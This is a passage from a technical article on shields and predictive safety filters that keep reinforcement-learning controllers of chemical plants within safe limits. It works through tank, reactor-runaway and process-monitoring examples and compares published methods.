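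However, the two shields differed in when they were added as well as in position. The pre-shield was active throughout training, whereas the post-shield was added only afterwards and had to override behaviour the policy had already learned. The 39% may therefore be mostly due to adding the shield late. A plant that adds a shield to a trained policy would face the same problem.

### Learning the model from experience

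When no model is available to start from, one can be built during training. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that records which actions the policy tried and what followed, then infers a simplified model that reproduces the records. The program computes a shield from the model and updates both as more records arrive. It treats states that behave alike as the same state, so the shield can block an action that has failed in similar situations, even if it has not failed in the current one. Actions with no record count as safe, because otherwise the policy could not explore.

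They tested this on seven simulated tasks, including the 100-litre water tank, and repeated each training run 30 times. In all seven, training with the dynamic shield produced fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than training without a shield or with an older method for unknown systems. Compared with unshielded training, the number of these episodes fell by about 77% in a car-racing task, but by 20%, from about 7,000 to 5,600, in a task with two robots on a grid. Training on the water tank took 101 minutes instead of 31.

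The method guarantees safety only in the limit, once the records cover enough of the system's behaviour. That may be acceptable on a simulator, where an overflow does no damage, but a real tank would probably have to overflow several times before the shield could prevent it.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a more cautious way to learn from data, which starts from an initial safe set and uses one batch of data to propose a new one. The shield adopts the new set only after the method certifies it using a separate batch. The safety guarantee is still probabilistic and holds only for a restricted class of models.

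### How much risk to allow

A worst-case shield can be too strict to use. If the model includes the possibility that a valve sticks, the valve can stick at the worst moment every time, and there may be no safe action left. Leaving the possibility out would be too optimistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced probabilistic shields, which instead account for how likely each outcome is.

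Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1), summed over the possible next states s′.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps if every later action is the safest available. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold, ε.

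Suppose that an open valve in the seven-level tank adds 2 in one step out of ten and 1 in the others. Opening the valve at level 2 causes an overflow only if both steps add 2, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Opening it at level 3 has a risk of 19%. With ε = 5%, the shield allows the valve to open at level 2 but not at level 3.

Most such shields need a finite horizon. Over unlimited time, even an event with a tiny probability in each step will almost certainly happen, so nearly every action would look unacceptable.

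The threshold also does not limit the total risk, because the shield applies it to each decision separately. A policy that opens the valve at level 2 a hundred times, with a 1% risk each time, has a 63% chance of causing at least one overflow, although every decision is within the 5% threshold. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their review. The shield could instead track the risks already taken, but this is harder to compute and can penalise a policy for dangers it has already survived. Plant operators would therefore need to derive ε from the number of risky decisions they expect in a year.

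In the review's own simulation, a delivery drone flew between buildings in gusty wind, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions, but with ε = 0 the drone took a long detour and earned less reward than with ε = 3% or 5%.

If no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows only the least risky one. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that compares each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always passes. The shield can, for example, allow any action with up to twice the lowest risk. However, the risk has no fixed ceiling. If the safest action has a 30% chance of ending in failure, an action with a 60% chance is also allowed.

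### What happens when the plant is bigger than a tank?

A section of a chemical plant might have ten variables that matter, such as temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. If each is divided into 20 cells, the table has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, states. According to the review by Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, so this table is thousands of times too big.

Simulating the whole table would take too long. With only two starting points for each of the ten variables, each cell needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 simulations for every action. The whole table would need about 10¹⁶ simulations per action, or more than 300 years at a million simulations a second. A valve that can be set anywhere between closed and open adds more actions to check, although filters that find a safe action by optimisation don't have to list them.

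Newer software has made shields easier to use but has not removed this limit. Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, connects a program that computes shields to standard reinforcement-learning tools, so a user can build a shield in a few lines of code. The user still has to supply a model of the plant, and the program stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces.

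Engineers can make the table smaller by *abstraction*, which means leaving out detail that does not affect safety. Keeping four of the ten variables leaves 160,000 states, but the guarantee then depends on having kept the right four. For the acrylic-resin reactor described earlier, those four would have to include the amount of inhibitor, unless the shield allowed for any amount at every step. Allowing for any amount preserves the guarantee, but it might leave no action that is safe in the worst case.

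Larger cells also shrink the table, and they too can make the shield stricter. When Brorholt and colleagues used a coarser grid of 280,000 cells for the oil pump, the calculation classed even the starting state as unsafe, so it produced no usable shield.

Another option is to *shield one loop* at a time. A tank with three relevant variables has only 8,000 states. Its shield must assume limits on the rest of the plant's behaviour, such as a maximum inflow, and the guarantee ends when a neighbouring unit exceeds them. Separate shields can also conflict. If one tank drains into another and both are nearly full, the upper tank's shield may require the valve between them to open while the lower tank's shield requires it to stay closed.

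In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) model parts of the safety requirements separately and combine them into a shield. They report that it kept policies safe in environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle. That is a big improvement, but adding two plant variables, each divided into 20 cells, would multiply the number of states by 400.

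Instead of building a complete table, designers can *compute the shield online*, checking only the states the plant could reach soon. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues did this for Atari games, using only the game emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested an online shield on a two-player version of the game Snake. While the snake moves along a corridor, the computer calculates the risk of each possible turn at the next junction.

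Calculation time grew exponentially with the horizon. Up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and close to 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar task with a ten-step horizon.

An online shield cannot guarantee safety for unlimited time, because it can allow an action that is safe up to the horizon but leaves no good options afterwards, as the one-step check did in the seven-level tank. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that their method has no upper limit on computing time, so the result may come too late. They recommend it only where the controller can safely wait. Control decisions in a chemical plant are often far enough apart to leave time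 for the calculation, but a running process has no neutral setting, so the shield would also need to have checked beforehand that waiting is safe.

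## How does a predictive filter find a safe action while the plant runs?

A predictive safety filter passes an action only if it can find a plan that starts with that action, keeps the plant within its limits, and ends in a state from which the plant can stay safe indefinitely. The condition on the final state addresses the main weakness of an online shield, which doesn't check what happens after its horizon. The filter plans only from the plant's present state, so it doesn't need a table of 10¹³ states.

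### The nearest safe action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step k. It receives the measured state x(k) and the policy's proposed action, u_L. It then searches for a plan of N actions, u₀, u₁ and so on, that minimises

‖u_L − u₀‖,

the distance between the policy's action and the first action of the plan. The plan has to meet these conditions:

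| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| x₀ = x(k) | The plan starts from the plant's present state |
| xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | Each predicted state follows from the one before it, according to the simulator f |
| xᵢ in X | Every predicted state is within the plant's limits |
| uᵢ in U | Every action is one the valves and motors can carry out |
| (xᵢ, uᵢ) in Z | The plan stays in conditions where the simulator is known to be accurate |
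| x_N in S | The last state lies in the terminal set, a region already known to be safe |

If the policy's action can start such a plan, the distance is zero and the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest action that can start one. As in MPC, the filter sends only the first action of each plan to the plant, then plans again.

An MPC works under nearly the same conditions, but its plan has to bring the plant close to a target. The filter's plan only has to be safe, because it is a fallback that the plant will probably never follow to the end. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that designing a filter is therefore generally easier than designing a good controller. But the filter still needs a plant model and an optimiser that runs fast enough for the process, and a plant that has both could run an MPC instead. The filter is worth adding only if the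 learned policy does better than that MPC would.

The terminal set S can be much smaller than the full safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest a region around a stable steady state, or one chosen from expert knowledge of the system. For the acrylic-resin reactor described earlier, S might contain the states in which the feeds are closed and the cooling can remove all the heat that the remaining monomer could release.

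When the policy sets several things at once, which safe action is "nearest" depends on the units. A filter that treats 1 °C and 1 bar as equal changes might make a drastic change in pressure to avoid changing a temperature set point. Engineers can fix this by weighting the change in each setting.

### What if there is no plan?

When the optimiser finds no plan of the full length N, the filter searches for a plan of N − j steps, where j is the number of steps since it last found a full plan. At least one such plan exists, because the unused part of the last full plan has that length and ends in the terminal set.

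After N failures in a row, the plant has reached the terminal set. A terminal controller then takes over. This is a simple control rule that engineers have shown keeps the plant within its limits from any state in the set. The filter continues to search for a full plan at every step, and as soon as it finds one, it evaluates the policy's proposals again.

One successful plan is therefore enough to keep the plant safe at all later steps. Each action leads to a state within the limits, from which the plant can follow the rest of the plan until the terminal controller takes over. This argument requires the simulator to be correct for every state along the plan, and a valid plan to exist when the filter is switched on. If the plant can no longer be kept within its limits at that point, no filter can help. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for imperfect models, which tightens the limits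 along the plan and guarantees safety with a chosen probability.

If the optimiser runs out of time, the filter can also apply the next action of the last stored plan, which it has already checked.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum. A policy had to learn to swing it from hanging down (0°) to standing upright (180°) without passing 185° on one side or 60° on the other. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30° of the bottom, where the terminal controller could leave the motor off. The filter planned 20 steps ahead with a model updated from data after each attempt. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, the policy could swing the pendulum up and had not broken any limit. The same learning method broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. But a pendulum has only two state variables,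 so the test gives little idea of the computing time for a distillation column.

### A tank with a slow valve

A case with two variables is small enough to solve by hand. Let x be the level in a tank as a fraction of the highest level allowed, and let v be the rise in level per step. The inlet valve moves slowly, so the controller can change v by at most 0.1 per step. With a prime marking the next value,

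x′ = x + v, v′ = v + u, |u| ≤ 0.1, x ≤ 1.

The level is 0.7 and rising by 0.1 per step. The policy asks for u = +0.1, which opens the valve further.

After one step the level would be 0.8 and rising by 0.2. Even if the controller then closed the valve as fast as possible (full braking, u = −0.1 at each step), the level would reach 1.0 and then 1.1. The policy's action is therefore unsafe, although the level after it is only 0.8.

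The terminal set contains all states in which the level is steady and at most 1. The terminal controller does not move the valve. If the filter applies some action u first and then brakes fully, the level peaks at 0.9 + 2u (for u between 0 and 0.1), which stays within the limit only if u is at most 0.05. The filter therefore changes the policy's +0.1 to +0.05. The rest of its plan is −0.1 and then −0.05, which brings the level to 0.95 and then to rest at 1.0.

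This plan needs three steps. With a horizon of two, the level can come to rest in time only if u₀ is 0 or less, so the filter would return 0. With a horizon of one, the filter would have to brake fully at once. A horizon longer than three would not change the result here.

A predictive filter with a short horizon remains safe but intervenes more, because fewer plans reach the terminal set in time. In the forecast-based stop, a short horizon could cause the filter to miss a danger.

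### Simulating the backup instead

The filter can avoid the optimisation by relying on a single fixed backup controller. Bastani (2019) proposed this method, called model predictive shielding, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. At each step, the filter simulates the learned policy's action for one step and then the backup controller for the rest of the horizon. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in the terminal set, the filter applies the policy's action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

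The backup controller is safe at that moment because the previous check showed that it could recover from the plant's current state. As long as the model is right and the first state was recoverable, the plant can always recover. As Bastani and Li describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, the policy runs freely while the plant is well inside the region from which the backup can recover, and the backup takes over at the region's edge.

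The safe set consists of the states from which the backup recovers. The filter does not need to compute this set in advance, because it can check whether a state belongs to it by running one simulation.

In the slow-valve tank, the backup controller brakes until the level is steady. If full braking followed the policy's action of +0.1, the level would reach 1.1, so the filter rejects that action and applies the backup's −0.1. The optimising filter found that +0.05 was safe, but this filter can only choose between the policy's action and the backup's.

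Model predictive shielding tests whether the plant could still be rescued after one more step of the policy, whereas the test in Yokogawa's stopping patent is whether the policy's command leads to an abnormality. In the filling tank described earlier, a 12-minute forecast stopped the policy at once, at 2.4 m. Model predictive shielding with a check every minute would let the policy continue until 2.84 m. At 4 cm a minute, one more minute of the policy and three minutes of handover would then raise the level just to the trip at 3.0 m. This gives the policy much more time to correct itself, but an operator would already have had an alarm at 2.8 m.

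### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A barrier function gives the filter a way to act gradually. It is a function h(x) of the plant's state that is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. With α(h) = 0.5h per minute, a margin of 2 may fall at a rate of 1 per minute, but a margin of 0.2 only at 0.1 per minute.

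Many plant models have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then linear in the action u, so the filter can find the nearest allowed action by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

The hard part is finding a suitable h. The distance to the limit, 1 − x, does not work for the slow-valve tank. When the level is 0.8 and rising by 0.2 per step, this distance is still 0.2, but an overflow is already unavoidable. A useful barrier function must account for how quickly the valve can respond.

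A *backup control barrier function* solves this by simulating a backup controller. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a comparative review, write it as

h(x) = min { min h_C(φ_τ(x)) for τ from 0 to T, h_S(φ_T(x)) }.

Here φ_τ(x) is the predicted state at time τ if the backup controller took over now. The function h_C measures the margin to the plant's limits, and h_S measures how far inside the terminal set the manoeuvre ends. The barrier function is therefore the smallest margin along the manoeuvre, including its end. The filter normally runs the backup controller only in simulation, and corrects the policy's action just enough to satisfy the barrier condition.

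In the slow-valve tank, the margin is the space left after full braking. It starts at 0.2, because braking at once would stop the level at 0.8. If the filter lets the margin halve at each step, the margin after the first action must be at least 0.1, and the largest action that leaves this much is u = 0. If the filter could use the whole margin in one step, it would return +0.05, as the optimising filter does.

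The next table continues the example for five steps, with the policy outputting +0.1 every time. Each cell gives the level and, in brackets, the action the filter then sends to the valve.

| Step | Optimising filter | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 (+0.05) | 0.70 (−0.10) | 0.70 (0) |
| 1 | 0.80 (−0.10) | 0.80 (+0.10) | 0.80 (−0.05) |
| 2 | 0.95 (−0.05) | 0.80 (−0.10) | 0.90 (−0.025) |
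| 3 | 1.00 (0) | 0.90 (+0.10) | 0.95 (−0.013) |
| 4 | 1.00 (0) | 0.90 (−0.10) | 0.975 (−0.006) |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.988 |

The optimising filter allows most of the policy's proposed action, but at step 1 full braking is the only safe action, so a slightly sticky valve would cause an overflow. The switching filter reverses the valve at every step, which would wear it out. For a real tank, the barrier filter's slow approach to the limit looks best of the three, although an optimising filter with a tighter limit could leave a similar safety margin.

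### Barriers over several steps

In the slow-valve tank, an action changes v at once but does not affect the level until the step after next. A barrier condition that checks only the level one step ahead therefore gives the same result for good and bad actions. Delays like this are common in process plants, where a change in steam flow may take minutes to affect the temperature.

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, address this problem with a filter called RAMPS, which applies the barrier condition over several steps. It requires that

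margin after j steps ≥ λʲ · (present margin) + Eⱼ, for every j up to the horizon.

λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink, and Eⱼ is a reserve for the model's accumulated error. RAMPS learns a linear model of the system from data, so finding the nearest safe action is again a quadratic program. The model can be an ordinary linear regression on the measurements or a Koopman model, in which a neural network first converts the measurements into quantities that change roughly linearly.

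The RAMPS paper reports the number of safety violations during training on three simulated walking and running robots. In the following table, "best trained-in method" is the best of three methods that teach the policy to respect limits, and SPICE is an earlier shield, given a Koopman model to make the comparison fair.

| Robot | Best trained-in method | SPICE | RAMPS, linear regression | RAMPS, Koopman |
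|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeHopper | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 |
| SafeCheetah | 122 | 169 | 7 | 26 |
| SafeAnt | 1,221 | failed | 162 | 111 |

Ambadkar and colleagues report reductions of over 75%, 87% and 92% relative to the trained-in methods. The averages in their table give 72%, 79% and 91% for the Koopman version, which is still a large improvement. The plain regression did better than the neural network on one of the three robots, which is encouraging for plants because their engineers often already have linear models.

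But the filter let through more than a hundred violations on two of the robots while RAMPS was learning its model along with the policy. The number levelled off early in training. For a chemical plant, this kind of learning should take place on a simulator.

### When the policy is judged by its backup

Model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions share a flaw that Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". Both filters evaluate the policy's safety by checking whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even when the policy would have stayed safe without the backup.

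Suppose a plant's backup manoeuvre is to divert a feed into a spare tank, and another unit is about to occupy that tank for ten minutes. Model predictive shielding diverts the feed immediately, even though nothing is wrong with the main process, because the manoeuvre won't work a minute from now.

A filter called *gatekeeper* avoids this by trying several switching times. It simulates the policy for a period T_S, then the backup controller, and looks for the longest T_S that keeps the whole trajectory safe. If it finds one longer than zero, the policy continues. In the spare-tank example, the policy can run safely until the tank is free again, so the filter would leave the feed unchanged.

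Model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time, the next step. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper does not override the policy in any state where model predictive shielding leaves it in control, and possibly in other states too. A similar result holds for backup barrier functions, except at the edge of the region where the barrier filter stays inactive.

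The comparison used two simulations, each with five random starting conditions. In one, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly passed through. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove along a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to change to a lane further over. Both simulations used conventional controllers instead of a learned policy.

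| Filter | Hallway: steps under the original controller | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: steps under the original controller | Average computing time (hallway / highway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel simulations | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

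In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back into the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached its destination. On the highway, they made the car change lanes unnecessarily.

These results probably show gatekeeper at its best, because one of the review's co-authors helped develop it and both scenarios have a backup manoeuvre that is available only some of the time. The filters differ less when the backup always works, as full braking does in the slow-valve tank. From a level of 0.7 in that tank, the policy's constant +0.1 is unsafe whatever the switching time, so gatekeeper also applies the backup's −0.1.

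The extra freedom Gatekeeper gives the policy carries a risk that matters more in a plant than in these simulations. While the spare tank is occupied, the plant has no working backup and depends on a closed-loop forecast of the policy's behaviour. If a valve sticks during those ten minutes, the forecast is wrong and there may be no safe action left. Model predictive shielding would have intervened unnecessarily, but it would have kept a backup available throughout. In a plant, it seems wise to use the longer search only when some other protection is in place while the backup is unavailable.

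Kim and colleagues note that if the longest period the search tries is too short, or the periods are too far apart, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding, so the search adds very little. A five-minute search would be useless for the spare tank, because the tank is occupied for ten minutes.

### A better backup means fewer interventions

The backup controller also determines how much freedom the policy has. If it can recover from only a few states, all these filters intervene early. In the slow-valve tank, suppose the backup could brake by only 0.025 per step, perhaps because it was designed cautiously for normal operation. From a level of 0.7 rising by 0.1, the level would then peak at 0.95 even if the backup took over immediately. An action of zero would let the level rise at the same rate for one more step, raising the peak to 1.05. The filter would therefore have to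 reject that action, although it would be safe if the backup could brake fully.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to train the backup. It learns to reach a small terminal set quickly and safely, where a simple linear controller takes over. Engineers only have to prove that the linear controller is safe, because the filter simulates the learned part from the plant's current state at every check. If the learned backup performs badly in simulation from some state, the filter does not count that state as safe. The method kept two simulated systems, a vehicle in a lane and a ten-variable quadrotor drone, safe in all tests and performed better than the alternatives. However, the guarantee assumes that the model is known exactly, so it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

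A backup controller can recover well and still reduce production, because it is usually designed only to reach safety. *Dynamic model predictive shielding*, introduced in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), plans the recovery instead of using a fixed controller. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the filter as looking for the route back to safety that earns the most reward. If higher flow earned more reward in the slow-valve tank, such a planner might find the +0.05 that the switching filter missed. However, the filter again has to solve a planning problem, which the fixed backup had avoided.

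Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) make the same criticism of fixed fallback controllers and of shields that pick a safe action at random. Their shield simulates what would follow each safe action and updates the policy's estimates of which is best. Short prediction horizons were enough to improve performance in their tests, but they tested on gridworlds (small maps of squares), where the effects of an action appear much sooner than in a large heated vessel.

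### Filters for chemical processes

Much of this research comes from robotics, where the backup action is often to brake or hover. A chemical process rarely has such a simple safe action, since closing a feed may cool one vessel and overheat another. An MPC is a natural backup because it can coordinate several valves while accounting for the limits.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses such a backup for systems with random disturbances. The backup is a robust MPC, which plans actions that keep the system within its limits across a range of disturbances.

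A fixed allowance for uncertainty has to be large enough for the worst conditions, so it is too cautious the rest of the time. *Safe reinforcement learning via adaptive robust model predictive shielding* (Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia, Computers & Chemical Engineering, March 2026) addresses this problem. According to TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*, the filter simulates each action the policy proposes and replaces it with a backup action if it detects a future violation. An adaptive safety parameter makes the filter more or less cautious depending on the uncertainty in the system. For example, such a filter could keep a wide margin just after a change of feedstock and reduce it once the forecasts match the measurements again.

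The backup controller is an approximate version of a robust nonlinear MPC. The approximation matters because model predictive shielding simulates the backup over its whole horizon at every check. With a full MPC as the backup, each simulated step would require its own optimisation, so a check with a 20-step horizon and half a second per optimisation would take 10 seconds. An approximation, usually a function fitted in advance to the MPC's decisions, takes a tiny fraction of that time.

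TU Dortmund says the design reduces unnecessary interventions while keeping the safety guarantees, and that the backup is fast enough for real-time use. It does not name a test process or give figures for violations, interventions or computing time. The design suits a chemical plant well, but we can't estimate from this account how many interventions a plant would avoid.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Imperial College London and Shell, presents a method that corrects the policy's actions instead of switching to a backup. The policy learns from historical operating data, without experiments on the plant. During operation, an extra layer adjusts its actions using a learned function that is convex in the action. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a downhill search can't get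 stuck in a false minimum, which makes the correction quick and predictable. The paper tests the method on a simulated reactor for an exothermic polymerisation, the same type of process as the acrylic-resin reactor. However, historical data rarely covers operation near the plant's limits, where corrections matter most.

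## Which conditions should count as an abnormality?

Every filter described so far depends on limits that somebody chose beforehand. In the tank examples the choice was easy, because a level has an obvious maximum. A chemical plant has hundreds of measurements, and in some dangerous states every one of them stays within its usual range. Engineers can use six kinds of condition to define an abnormality, and each misses hazards that another can catch.

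### Limits on predicted values

The simplest condition compares forecasts with fixed limits. The filter intervenes if

x̂ᵢ(t + k) > Lᵢ − mᵢ, for any variable i and any step k up to the horizon,

where x̂ᵢ is the predicted value, Lᵢ the limit and mᵢ a safety margin. Lower limits work the same way with the signs reversed.

Many of the limits come from equipment design, such as the pressure a vessel can withstand, and others come from chemistry. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) uses a simulated reactor, based on a real incident, that must stay below 480 K. At that temperature a second reaction becomes significant, and it gives off enough heat to run out of control. The plant's existing alarm and trip settings are also useful, because engineers have already justified them. The filter's limit has to be lower than the trip setting, or the trip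 will act first.

Engineers find less obvious limits through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of designers, operators and safety specialists goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and composition. For "more temperature" in a reactor, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist. From the answers, the filter's designers learn which variables to predict and at what values they become dangerous. In the acrylic-resin reactor described earlier, asking about "more inhibitor" in the feed would have pointed to the variable that gave the early warning.

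A HAZOP done before the learned policy was introduced may need repeating, because the policy can move several set points at once in ways an operator never would.

Some projects limit the policy's output instead of the predicted state. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes two, one by ENEOS and Preferred Networks and one by Yokogawa and JSR. Both require the learned component's output to stay within a range that allows safe operation. This rules out absurd commands, but a steam valve setting of 70% can be within the range and still overheat a vessel whose cooling has failed. A limit on the predicted temperature catches that case if the simulator includes the cooling failure, but it still misses hazards in variables that nobody listed.

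### How much margin?

The margin depends mainly on how long the replacement controller needs to take effect. If the filter tests measured values without a forecast, the margin must be at least

m = r·d + e,

where r is the fastest rise that engineers consider credible, d is the delay before the replacement takes effect, and e is the measurement error. Suppose a reactor trips at 110 °C, its temperature can rise by 1.5 °C a minute, the backup controller needs four minutes, and the thermometer may be wrong by 1 °C. The margin is then 7 °C, so the filter has to act at 103 °C.

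As with the filling tank, a forecast that looks far enough ahead already includes the temperature rise during the handover. The margin then only has to cover errors, so the filter could let the predicted temperature reach perhaps 108 °C. This gives the policy more freedom whenever the temperature is rising slowly, but it makes the plant more dependent on the simulator's accuracy.

Both calculations assume a steady rise, but in a reaction that gives off heat, the rise can accelerate. If the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute and that rate doubles every two minutes, the reactor gains 4.3 °C during a four-minute handover and almost 22 °C during an eight-minute one. With a steady rise, it would gain 2 °C and 4 °C. For such a process it is better to set the margin in minutes, so that the filter intervenes when the predicted time to the trip falls below the handover time plus a reserve.

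### Reactions that run away

The rise accelerates because a reaction's heat production can grow exponentially with temperature, while the cooling grows only linearly, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre.

Two hypothetical reactors are both at a steady 90 °C. In each, the reaction releases enough heat to warm the contents by 2 °C a minute, and this rate doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Reactor A has coolant at 80 °C, which cools the contents by 0.2 °C a minute for each degree of difference between them. Reactor B has a dirty cooling surface, so its contents cool by only 0.1 °C a minute per degree, and its coolant runs at 70 °C to compensate. In both reactors, the cooling exactly balances the heat from the reaction.

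Now a disturbance warms both reactors by 5 °C, which raises the heat release to 2.8 °C a minute. Reactor A's cooling rises to 3.0 °C a minute, so the reactor returns to 90 °C. Reactor B's cooling rises only to 2.5 °C a minute, so it keeps getting hotter.

Before the disturbance, neither a temperature limit nor a limit on the rate of rise could distinguish the two. A runaway criterion can, because it tests how the balance changes with temperature. A simple version intervenes if

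∂(heating − cooling)/∂T > 0.

At 90 °C this slope is about −0.06 per minute in reactor A and +0.04 in reactor B. In reactor A it turns positive at about 95 °C, five degrees below the point of no return at 100 °C.

This version assumes that the amount of reactant stays constant, and that assumption can be dangerous. Ball (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, analysed the production of the explosives nitroglycerine and RDX in continuously fed reactors. Both processes can develop dangerous temperature oscillations that a steady-state heat balance does not reveal. A hot spell uses up reactant, which slows the reaction, and then fresh reactant builds up and feeds the next hot spell.

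A *divergence criterion* takes the concentration C into account as well. It intervenes if

∂(dT/dt)/∂T + ∂(dC/dt)/∂C > 0.

Near a steady state, a positive sum means the state is unstable, and the sum is always positive when two-variable oscillations of this kind grow. A negative sum doesn't prove stability, so the heat-balance test is still needed. *A refined divergence-based runaway detection criterion for tubular reactors* (Andriani, Pio and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of test for reactors in which material flows through a tube.

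Runaway criteria can also be used to train the policy. Kummer's *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering* outlines the idea behind *Reactor runaway aware RL Agents for safe reactor operation*, a 2026 paper by Fricz, Szatmári and colleagues. A criterion identifies the runaway, and the agent receives a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Kummer lists a trial in a laboratory pilot plant as future work. A policy trained this way should rarely trigger a filter that uses the same criterion, but the filter would miss the same runaways that the criterion missed during training.

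### Normal values in an abnormal combination

A heater's steam flow averages 10 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 1, and the outlet temperature averages 120 °C with a standard deviation of 2. The two normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day the flow is 11.5 tonnes an hour and the temperature is 117 °C. Each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, but extra steam should have made the outlet hotter. The heater may be dirty, or a sensor may be wrong.

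The *Mahalanobis distance* D measures how unusual a combination is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of measurements, μ their averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. For two variables this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. The strange pair gives D² = 45. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary readings exceed 9.2.

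When a plant has dozens of correlated sensors, engineers usually apply *principal component analysis* first, which finds the few directions in which the measurements normally vary together. The statistic T² measures how far the plant has moved along those directions. The residual statistic, called Q or squared prediction error, measures how far it has moved away from them. The heater has one main direction, in which flow and temperature rise together.

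| Steam flow | Temperature | D² (limit 9.2) | T² (limit 6.6) | Q (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 t/h | 123 °C | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 11.5 t/h | 117 °C | 45 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 14 t/h | 128 °C | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0 |

D² and Q both detect the strange pair, but T² misses it because the pair breaks the usual relationship without moving along it. In the last row, the relationship holds but both values are very high, which may only mean that the plant is producing more. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (Zhang, 2026) replaces the straight-line directions with a neural network but still declares a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit.

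These statistics need a definition of normal, and a plant can have several normal operating modes. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) examines a simulated plant that makes two products in equal amounts in one mode and in a ratio of 90 to 10 in another. One boundary fitted around all the modes is so wide that a moderate fault fits inside it. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, point out that such a detector finds slow faults, such as a decaying catalyst, only once the deviation is large. If the boundary covers only one mode, every change of mode causes a false alarm. They propose a separate boundary for each operating condition and for the transitions between them, but have tested their detector only under fixed conditions.

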